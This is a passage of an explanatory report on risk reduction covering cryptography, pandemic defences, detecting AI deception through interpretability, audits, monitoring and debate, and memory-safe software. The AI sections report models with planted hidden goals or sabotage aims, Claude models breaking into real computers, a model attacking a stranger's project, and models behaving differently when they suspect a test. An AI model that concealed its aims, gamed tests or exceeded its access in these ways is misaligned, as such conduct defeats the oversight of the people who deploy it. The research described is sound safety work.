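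Nobody has proved that the problems behind today's encryption are hard. People trust the encryption because many capable mathematicians have tried to solve those problems efficiently and failed. One method, the one-time pad, provides secrecy that doesn't depend on a hard problem. It uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, but the two parties must first share the whole key in secret, which is impractical for most purposes.

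In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* after telling the US government about cryptographic weaknesses their research had found. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked them to pause their cryptography research, but they announced no pause in the statement.

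Because the findings are restricted, outsiders can't judge whether longer keys would be enough or whether some systems need replacing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that companies should disclose such discoveries carefully but not slow the research. She pointed out that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders a head start of unknown length, and they need to use it to prepare replacements.

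Replacing an encryption method takes more cooperation than using one. A bank can choose a longer key by itself if its software allows it, but it can't switch to a new method until its customers' browsers support that method. Unlike a software patch, the new method doesn't protect old messages that somebody has already copied. If the old encryption fails, whoever holds those copies can read them.

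## Biodefence by restricting access and by blocking infection

A new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and a virus can spread around the world in that time. People worried about deliberate pandemics have therefore looked for other defences. One mirrors the problem: dangerous knowledge and materials are too easy to get, so governments and companies should restrict access to them. The other is to stop people from infecting one another, whoever released the pathogen.

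Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued for both restricting access and blocking infection in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to cause a pandemic single-handedly if research continued on its course. He wanted to delay this by restricting access, because the defences weren't ready. He also wanted to detect outbreaks early by reading all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular germs, and to defend people by preventing nearly all infections.

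### Restricting access

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Under synthesis screening, the supplier checks each order against a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. Esvelt estimated that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold. He co-founded a foundation that offers screening software, so he has a stake in the idea. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, since governments had kept them from terrorists for 77 years without giving up nuclear power.

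Cutting access a hundredfold might cut attacks by less than that, because the most determined people will try hardest to keep their access. Suppose 30,000 people could get the materials, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing them in any year. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 26%. If only 300 people still have access, it falls to 0.3%. If those 300 are ten times as dangerous as the average, it falls to 3%, which is still a very large improvement.

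American suppliers used to screen voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, which must check customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, halfway through the decade in Esvelt's forecast. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market.

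*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report from *Science* in which Esvelt welcomes the new US rules on synthetic DNA and says they will make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help in natural pandemics too.

The best argument for screening is that it costs little and is available now. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, lists several free screening tools and finds that many suppliers already screen and favour a legal requirement. A requirement would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for one in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers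 to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for honest customers to buy, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

Screening needs wide agreement to work well, but it may not need a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules on who may sell in the United States could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening. A company that wants American customers would have its own reason to comply, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban gave countries a reason to join.

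AI developers restrict knowledge in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers typically train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor conversations for them, and they can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Screening has an advantage over all of these because a supplier ships a physical product, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and pass them on.

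### How respirators, clean air and ultraviolet light work

A powered respirator uses a battery-driven fan to draw air through a filter and blow it into a mask. Because the fan keeps pushing air in, leaks tend to flow outwards, so the fit matters less than with an ordinary mask. Esvelt estimated that a visitor sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, of which a good powered respirator would let through one to six. He called such dose estimates highly imprecise, and they are based on filter performance rather than on an outbreak in which people wore the equipment.

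In 2022 Esvelt wanted a respirator that nobody had yet built. It had to be comfortable enough to wear all day, leave most of the face visible, and protect an untrained person who wore it badly. He wanted governments to stockpile enough for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing, healthcare and critical manufactured goods, who make up about 10% of the American population. If those workers trust their equipment and keep working, everyone else can stay at home without running out of food.

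Respirators work only when people wear them, while clean indoor air protects people without any effort on their part. Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour, the number of times clean air replaces the room's volume in an hour. If the air mixes well, the share of germs left after *t* hours at λ air changes per hour is e^(−λ*t*). At two changes an hour, removing 90% of the germs takes 69 minutes. An aircraft cabin has more than 20, so it takes about seven minutes. Few buildings come close, because moving that much air is expensive and often noisy.

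A portable filter has the same effect by cleaning the air already in the room. HEPA filters, the most common high-grade type, trap nearly all the particles that reach them, so the fan's airflow limits how much air they can clean. A machine that cleans 300 cubic metres an hour provides eight air changes an hour in a 37.5-cubic-metre bedroom, but only about one and a half in a 195-cubic-metre lounge.

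Ultraviolet light disables germs without moving the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or point them at the ceiling. Far-ultraviolet light, usually with a wavelength of 222 nanometres, can shine on people directly. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets past the outer layer of skin or the film of tears on the eye, but a virus is far too small to block it this way.

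In the laboratory, a far-ultraviolet dose of 1–2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of germs in air or on surfaces. Room-scale results are harder to interpret. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen et al., 2026) cites an experiment in an occupied room where an intensity of 0.82 microwatts per square centimetre removed viruses as fast as 1,480 air changes an hour would. Based on the laboratory dose, that intensity should match only about three to seven air changes an hour. Either the virus was unusually easy to kill or the measurement was too high, so a building owner shouldn't count on the larger number.

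Light that disinfects the air in a room within minutes may not protect two people who are talking to each other. Esvelt thought the light would have to deliver a millijoule per square centimetre every second to do that. That is almost 800 times as bright as the common-room lamps in Kristensen and colleagues' trial, and eight hours of it would deliver more than 1,200 times the daily exposure limit used in the trial. Esvelt thought much higher limits might be safe, and suggested lamps that brighten only when somebody speaks, coughs or sneezes.

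### What happened in care homes

The best recent field trials took place in care homes, where respiratory infections are common and often dangerous. In the largest trial, researchers randomly assigned 91 English care homes, with 1,158 participating residents, to use portable HEPA filters for a winter or do without. The filters made no difference to respiratory infections, hospital admissions or staff sickness, according to the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*. The university estimates that English care homes would save £30 million a year by not buying them.

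The result is surprising because, as CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* notes, earlier research found that HEPA filters could reduce levels of the Covid virus by up to 99%. Nobody measured the air in the English homes, so the filters may have failed to clean it, or they may have cleaned it while residents caught infections in other ways. The university reports that homes generally followed the instructions, but Joseph Allen, an air-quality scientist at Harvard, told CIDRAP it wasn't clear how often the machines were on.

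Conventional ultraviolet light did slightly better. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) installed lamps in the communal areas of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in six-week periods over two years. Residents had 248 respiratory infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the data are compatible with a range from a 23% fall to a 9% rise. The researchers added a second analysis because the trial ran longer than planned, and it showed 12.2% fewer infections a week.

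Far-ultraviolet light has produced the most dramatic result, but in the weakest trial. Kristensen and colleagues followed 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes for six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms. They were 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, but chance could easily explain that difference.

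More light should not give people less protection. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and the home with the 88% fall had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms every day. With only one home in each group, the effect of the lamps can't be separated from other differences between the homes. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and list most of these problems.

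A better test of conventional ultraviolet light is under way in France. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial of 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Each home has working devices for one winter and dummies for another. Hidden filters block the light in the dummies, so nobody in the home can tell by looking which kind they have.

Laboratory and field results can both be right. Suppose lamps prevent 80% of infections in a lounge, but residents catch only a quarter of their infections there. The lamps then prevent 20% of all infections, and a trial in four homes could easily miss an effect of that size. Care homes may also be especially hard to protect, because staff have to wash, feed and lift residents at close range. The same lamps might do more in a school or an office, though that would need a separate trial.

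### How much protection would stop an outbreak?

*R*₀ is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or protected. If a measure covers a share *c* of the places or people involved in transmission, and prevents a share *e* of the infections there, this average becomes *R* = *R*₀(1 − *c* × *e*). An outbreak grows while *R* is above 1 and dies out when *R* is below 1. The table starts with 100 cases and an *R*₀ of 3, and does not include the immunity people gain from infection.

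| Coverage | Effectiveness | *R* | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 5.9 million |
| 80% | 80% | 1.08 | 216 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.84 | 17 |
| 10% (essential workers) | 100% | 2.7 | 2.1 million |
| 100% | 9% (the Australian result) | 2.73 | 2.3 million |

With 80% effectiveness, the outbreak starts to shrink once coverage passes 83%. Perfect respirators for essential workers would keep the water running but hardly slow the virus. Lamps that performed everywhere as they did in Australia would also hardly slow it. The reduction measured in a trial in one building is only a rough guide to *e*, but no field trial has yet given good reason to assume 80%.

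Weak measures are more useful in combination. If something else has already brought *R* down to 1.08, a further 9% reduction takes it to 0.98 and ends the outbreak. Against a virus as contagious as measles, with an *R*₀ of about 15, even full coverage at 80% effectiveness leaves *R* at 3. Esvelt thought the lamps available in 2022 would probably fail on their own against a new virus as contagious as measles.

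Vaccines can be far more effective than 9%, but each pathogen, and sometimes each new variant, needs its own. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Esvelt pointed out that omicron infected about a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. Some governments and companies hope to produce new vaccines in 100 days, which would have been too late for those people.

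Even when blocking infection doesn't stop an outbreak, it can slow the spread until the vaccine arrives. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days is 20 rounds. Starting from 100 cases, an outbreak with an *R* of 1.5 produces about 330,000 new cases in the last round, while one with an *R* of 1.08 produces 466. Filters also don't need to be redesigned for a new virus, because they trap particles whatever they contain. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a later plan by Esvelt and his colleagues, includes rapid medical research alongside protective equipment and healthier buildings.

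A nurse with a good respirator is safer whether or not anyone else has one, and a country can protect its own buildings without asking its neighbours. Stopping the spread requires protecting most people, so coordination is still a problem, but a milder one than in an AI race or a weakest-link good such as eradicating smallpox. In the example above, the outbreak still dies out if one building in ten lacks the equipment. Each owner who buys the equipment also benefits immediately, if it works. But the incentive to install it weakens as others do, because a building in a well-protected city has less infection to keep out.

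### The cost of waiting for physical defences

Fitting a country's buildings with new lamps would take more than a few months, and in 2022 the lamps were expensive. Esvelt put the cost at $10,000–20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or $1,000–2,000 per worker if ten people work in that space. He also cited an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. An employer would therefore have to prevent at least half of that loss to break even, and a 9% reduction would be worth only $180 per worker. Esvelt placed his hopes in light-emitting diodes, which would have to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete.

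Some people doubt that defence can keep up. Esvelt himself wrote that viruses can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or drugs, which is why he put delay first. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues more generally, in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that modern economies may be better at producing dangers than protection, because powerful technologies bring their developers profit while safeguards are public goods.

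This is a good argument for restricting access while defences are weak, but it doesn't show that defences must stay weak. Leigh treats the risk as depending on dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and policy can act on either. Screening slows the growth of dangerous capability, and respirators and clean air add to defensive capacity.

Used together, the two approaches reduce expected deaths multiplicatively. Suppose a deliberate pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, an average of 200,000 deaths a year. If screening halves the chance, the average falls to 100,000, and if better protection also halves the deaths, it falls to 50,000. The second measure saves 50,000 lives a year instead of the 100,000 it would have saved alone, so a government that has adopted one measure should expect somewhat less from the other. However, protection works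 just as well against a virus that comes from a farm or a forest, which screening does nothing to prevent.

Blocking infection might also make some attacks less likely. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Sherwood-Randall and McQuade's team at Harvard, combines synthesis screening, detection, tracing the culprit and recovery in a single plan. A blackmailer gains little by threatening a country that can contain the outbreak. Esvelt thought blackmailers could be partly deterred, but that people who simply want mass death could not. Against the second group, restricting access is the only one of the two approaches that acts before anyone falls ill.

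Governments could require screening now, but far-ultraviolet light first needs the trial that Esvelt proposed in 2022. Lamps would be fitted at all of an organisation's sites and switched on at a random half, and the occupants would be tested for infections over a year. Four years later, Kristensen and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of far-ultraviolet light and infection rates in care homes, and it was still running.

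## Can closer inspection defeat deception?

A deceptive AI model might behave better during a test than it otherwise would, because it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Interpretability and oversight are both attempts to overcome this problem, which doesn't arise when researchers test an air filter against a virus.

### Nanda's case against a reliable lie detector

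Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing the computations inside it. He used to think, as Amodei did in 2025, that this was a realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe. The argument was that a clever enough AI can say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its own thoughts should be much harder. In May 2025 Nanda wrote that he no longer accepted this argument. He thought people saw the deep flaws in judging a model by its outputs but didn't hold interpretability to the same standard.

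Interpretability tools miss things, partly because a model can spread one concept across many internal units that also serve other concepts. Researchers have no verified account of what a model is thinking to check the tools against, so it is hard to tell whether a new tool is better than the last one. Models also seem to contain many messy rules of thumb alongside the tidy mechanisms that researchers can describe. Most of the best results come from small or outdated models. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

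The hardest problem may be showing that a model has no mechanism for deceiving people. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and a search would find it 80% of the time if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. Nanda suggested 99.9% as a rough standard for high reliability. To bring the chance of a hidden mechanism down to 0.1%, the search would have to find such mechanisms 99.6% of the time.

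If developers understood nearly all of a model, they could avoid the search by running only the part they understood. Current explanations fall far short of that, even for small parts of a model. A very capable system might also hide something in the part people thought they understood.

Nanda was just as pessimistic about using outputs alone to check a superintelligent system. He also hedged his forecast, since thousands of AI systems researching interpretability might find something that people wouldn't. He concluded that interpretability should be one of several imperfect checks. One interpretability tool is a probe, a simple formula used to look for one known concept in a model's internal activity. It takes so little compute that a company can run it all the time and use a slower, more accurate check when the probe raises an alarm. Even a mediocre probe is useful if its mistakes differ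 from those of the other checks.

If a safe model and a dangerous one gave identical answers on every test, telling them apart would require evidence from inside the models. That is a good reason to keep working on interpretability, but it doesn't make the work more likely to succeed. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

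Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now tests its methods on tasks with a measurable result that are related to a safety goal, such as making a model believe it isn't in a test. Team members can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything useful.

The team had learned this from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features. In early 2024 it tried to improve the tools' scores for reconstructing that activity, and Nanda thinks he learned little from doing so. When the team tried practical tasks, it found that the tools were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple probes at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. This difference matters for deception because someone investigating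 a hidden aim usually doesn't know what it is.

### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers can test an investigator by planting a secret in a model and seeing whether the investigator finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on either sample conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models.

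The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target model and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations | 35.5% |
| Also have a helper model write varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
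| Also have a helper set up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Also have a helper write the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Also adjust the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, those trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made little difference on the models trained on conversations and given the same milder training.

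Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, even though Nanda had thought they were good at finding unexpected things, which was the task here. The investigator may be part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes underused its tools, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

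The best tool found the secret more than 80% of the time in the models trained on documents. Its advantage was modest for models trained on conversations and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession. A model that developed an aim during ordinary training might resemble neither group, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of catching a real deceiver.

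*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a similar test, using a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. An AI investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the goal about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick out the right answer.

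Investigators do better when the model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated investigator identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right only about 3% of the time. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result is reassuring mainly about models that don't try to hide.

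### Too many false alarms

A developer also has to watch models after release, when deception may be very rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive actions but also raises an alarm on 1% of honest ones. In a million actions, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all.

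To make half the alarms genuine, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. Adding a second detector could have nearly the same effect, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Deceptive actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 |
| Two detectors must agree, and their errors are independent | 90 | 100 |
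| Two detectors must agree, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 |
| Either of two independent detectors is enough | 99.75 | 19,898 |

This is why Nanda cares whether interpretability makes different mistakes from other checks. An interpretability tool that is no more accurate than the existing detector could still remove 99% of the false alarms. Two detectors that both react to the word "password" would be much less useful together.

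The developer can't tell from the number of alarms whether the model is deceptive either. An honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million actions, give or take roughly 100 by chance, while the deceptive model would set off 10,094. Examining some of the alarms carefully is far more useful. If the developer checks 500 at random, which takes around 42 hours, there is about a 99% chance that at least one is genuine. False alarms therefore make it hard to stop every deceptive action, but a developer can still discover that a model sometimes deceives, provided the person checking recognises deception when it is there.

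Some actions are worth blocking even on weak evidence. With these figures, blocking a suspicious action makes sense if letting a deceptive one through would do more than about 105 times as much harm as blocking an honest one. That might be true of deleting a company's only backup, but probably not of sending a routine email.

Anthropic has had to search for rare incidents on a far larger scale. Its July scan, which found the three break-ins described earlier, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude also had internet access. In August, staff found the missing transcripts, which included a fourth break-in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude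 reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years, so only AI could do the job. Claude found all four known incidents again, which is good evidence that it can recognise a break-in. This is weaker evidence that it can recognise subtler deception, which may leave no sign as obvious as a web address. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

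### Making two models argue

Debate is a form of oversight in which two strong models argue before a weaker judge, and training rewards whichever model convinces the judge. It is meant to make lying a losing strategy. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 while at OpenAI.

A board game shows why debate might work. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win from some position. If Black has 30 possible replies to each of White's next ten moves, a complete proof would have to cover about 590 trillion sequences of replies, far too many for a person to check. In a debate, the first AI plays White and a second AI plays Black. With perfect play on both sides, White wins if and only if the claim is true, so the judge only needs to know the rules and watch one game.

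"AI safety via debate" (2018) makes this argument using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem. The judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the question. If one adviser gives the judge a solution and its justification, the judge can settle the questions in a class called NP, which includes whether a sudoku has a solution. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and almost certainly much more.

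In this idealised setting, debate is an asymmetric strategy as well as a mirroring one. Suppose a liar supports a false conclusion with 100 claims, each of those with 100 smaller claims, and each of those with 100 smaller still, so that the argument rests on a million small claims. If it contains a flaw, the honest debater can point to a false claim at each level, and the judge has to check only the last one. Another level would give the liar 100 million small claims to defend but add only one step to the debate.

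An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and gives the example of testing whether a number is prime.

Suppose a liar claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 90. The claim about 81 to 90 is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97, and anyone can find that flaw with a calculator. But if the number has several hundred digits, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no published method would find them in a reasonable time. The honest debater then knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which. This gives the liar the advantage, because the liar can easily produce such arguments without needing to know which claim is false.

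The 2025 paper's solution is to stop requiring the honest debater to find the flaw. One model, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. If the prover disputes one of these probabilities, it must label the estimate too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

Suppose the prover makes 100 claims, knowing that one is false but not which. The estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't exploit these estimates, because it has no better idea of which claim is false. Multiplying the 100 probabilities gives only about 37%, so the argument no longer proves its conclusion. The estimates don't have to be perfect, as long as the prover lacks the computing power to tell them from the truth.

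The same treatment can defeat a true conclusion. If its only proof has 100 steps that neither model can check, the estimator can cast doubt on each step and the honest prover cannot answer. The result therefore assumes that a true conclusion has a stable argument, one that survives small errors in the estimates. The result's proof also shows that if the prover obfuscates again in the next round, an estimate is off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of claims. With 100 claims, that is 1 in 10,000 for each, or 1% if all the errors add up.

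When its assumptions hold, this form of debate lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as its opponent. This removes a dishonest debater's advantage, and the judge still does far less work than the debaters. However, training has to produce skilled debaters, and the judge has to be right about the smallest claims. Both are uncertain when the judge is a person whom a clever model might persuade. Debate is also better suited to checking an answer than to finding out a model's goals, because a model could argue honestly when an opponent might expose it and still misbehave at other times.

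### When the model suspects a test

Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability involved evaluation awareness. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, it found none, but the model was much better than earlier ones at recognising tests. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. They then subtracted the difference from its activity while it worked.

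If the internal activity were just two numbers, it might be (7, 4) for the test and (2, 4) for the real user. The difference is (5, 0), and subtracting it from (7, 4) gives (2, 4), the activity for a real user. A real model has thousands of such numbers, but the calculation is the same. After the subtraction, Sonnet 4.5 no longer seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the researchers could resume testing it. Nanda pointed out that the field's more ambitious methods had contributed nothing to this result. The subtraction may also alter other things about the model, so changes in its behaviour need to be interpreted carefully.

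Anthropic's newer models often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the news site 凤凰网 that summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may consider this without acting on it, just as an employee may wonder whether an email is one of the company's phishing tests and still deal with it as usual.

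Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects what a model does. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's tests, and another model scored them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% received a score meaning that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

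Suppose a model always behaves well when awareness of being tested shapes its choices, and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If awareness matters in 43% of tests, the developer will see misbehaviour in 1.14% of them, which is too low but not disastrously so. If awareness matters in 96% of tests, the developer will see only 0.08%, which is 25 times too low. Developers therefore need to know how much awareness changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect. Developers could estimate it by running the same tests with and without the subtraction that worked on Sonnet 4.5.

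A model may also behave worse if it thinks nobody real will be hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

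One recommendation is that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. In the four break-ins that Anthropic studied, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the computers it attacked were real. A model's belief that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure.

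### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic has to combine all this evidence to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. It gives four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It presents two of them as showing only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

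Several modest arguments can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose the odds that a model is misaligned start out even, and each argument cuts them by a factor of four. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance of misalignment to 1 in 257. But if all four depend on tests that the model recognised as tests, they may be little better than one argument, which would leave the chance at 20%.

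METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

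The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had taken on the work before Anthropic promised outside evaluators much more access, and it expects to carry out future reviews on different terms. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says the company removed nothing and that METR's conclusions didn't change.

A prison whose inmates can't climb the wall may be secure even if the guards are asleep, but it won't stay secure if they learn to climb it. AI capabilities are changing quickly. Six weeks after METR published its review, AISI reported that OpenAI's newest models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run.

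## Do removed problems stay removed?

A safeguard that relies on a model's weakness stops working when the model improves. A removal strategy should last longer because it removes the problem's cause. Software is a good place to check this, since programmers have removed whole classes of flaws and tracked the results.

### Memory errors

Many serious security flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside for a piece of data. Suppose a C program reserves 16 bytes for a user's name, and an attacker sends 24. C doesn't check the length automatically, so unless the programmer has added a check, the last eight bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If the program keeps the address of its next instruction there, the attacker can choose what the computer does next.

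Reviewers and testers can look for memory errors one at a time, but a memory-safe language prevents programmers from making them in ordinary code. Google has adopted one such language, Rust, for much of its Android phone software. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. The finished program also stops if it tries to write past the end of a reserved block of memory.

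Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years. OffSeq's *Rust Adoption Drives Android Memory Safety Bugs Below 20% for First Time* puts the number for 2024 at under 50. Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws fell by more than three quarters between 2019 and 2024, so growth in other flaws can't alone explain the falling share.

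Google did this mainly by writing new code in a different language, without rewriting most of the old code. Suppose a system contains 100 memory errors, and each year its programmers fix a fifth of them but introduce 20 more. The total stays at 100. If they stop introducing new ones, the total falls to 80 after one year and about 33 after five.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory errors per million lines. Google has found one in roughly five million lines of Rust. The Rust rate is uncertain because there may be undiscovered errors, but even 50 errors would make it only a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

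The one known error was in a program that decodes images, in a section of code marked "unsafe". These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code and let programmers do things the compiler can't check, such as communicate directly with hardware. Google fixed the error before release, and an older defence that puts forbidden zones around some blocks of memory would have stopped anyone from exploiting it. That is a good reason to keep older defences after removing a problem.

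Switching to Rust also seems to save Google time. Changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and programmers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google didn't assign the languages at random, so the Rust work may have been easier, though the comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers. If Rust does cause the saving, the equivalent of the alignment tax is negative, and a rival gains nothing by going back to C++.

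Rust leaves other kinds of error alone. A program that lets any user reset any other user's password can be perfectly memory-safe.

### Proving that a program won't crash

Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist, so much existing code will still need protection. One way to protect it is formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers.

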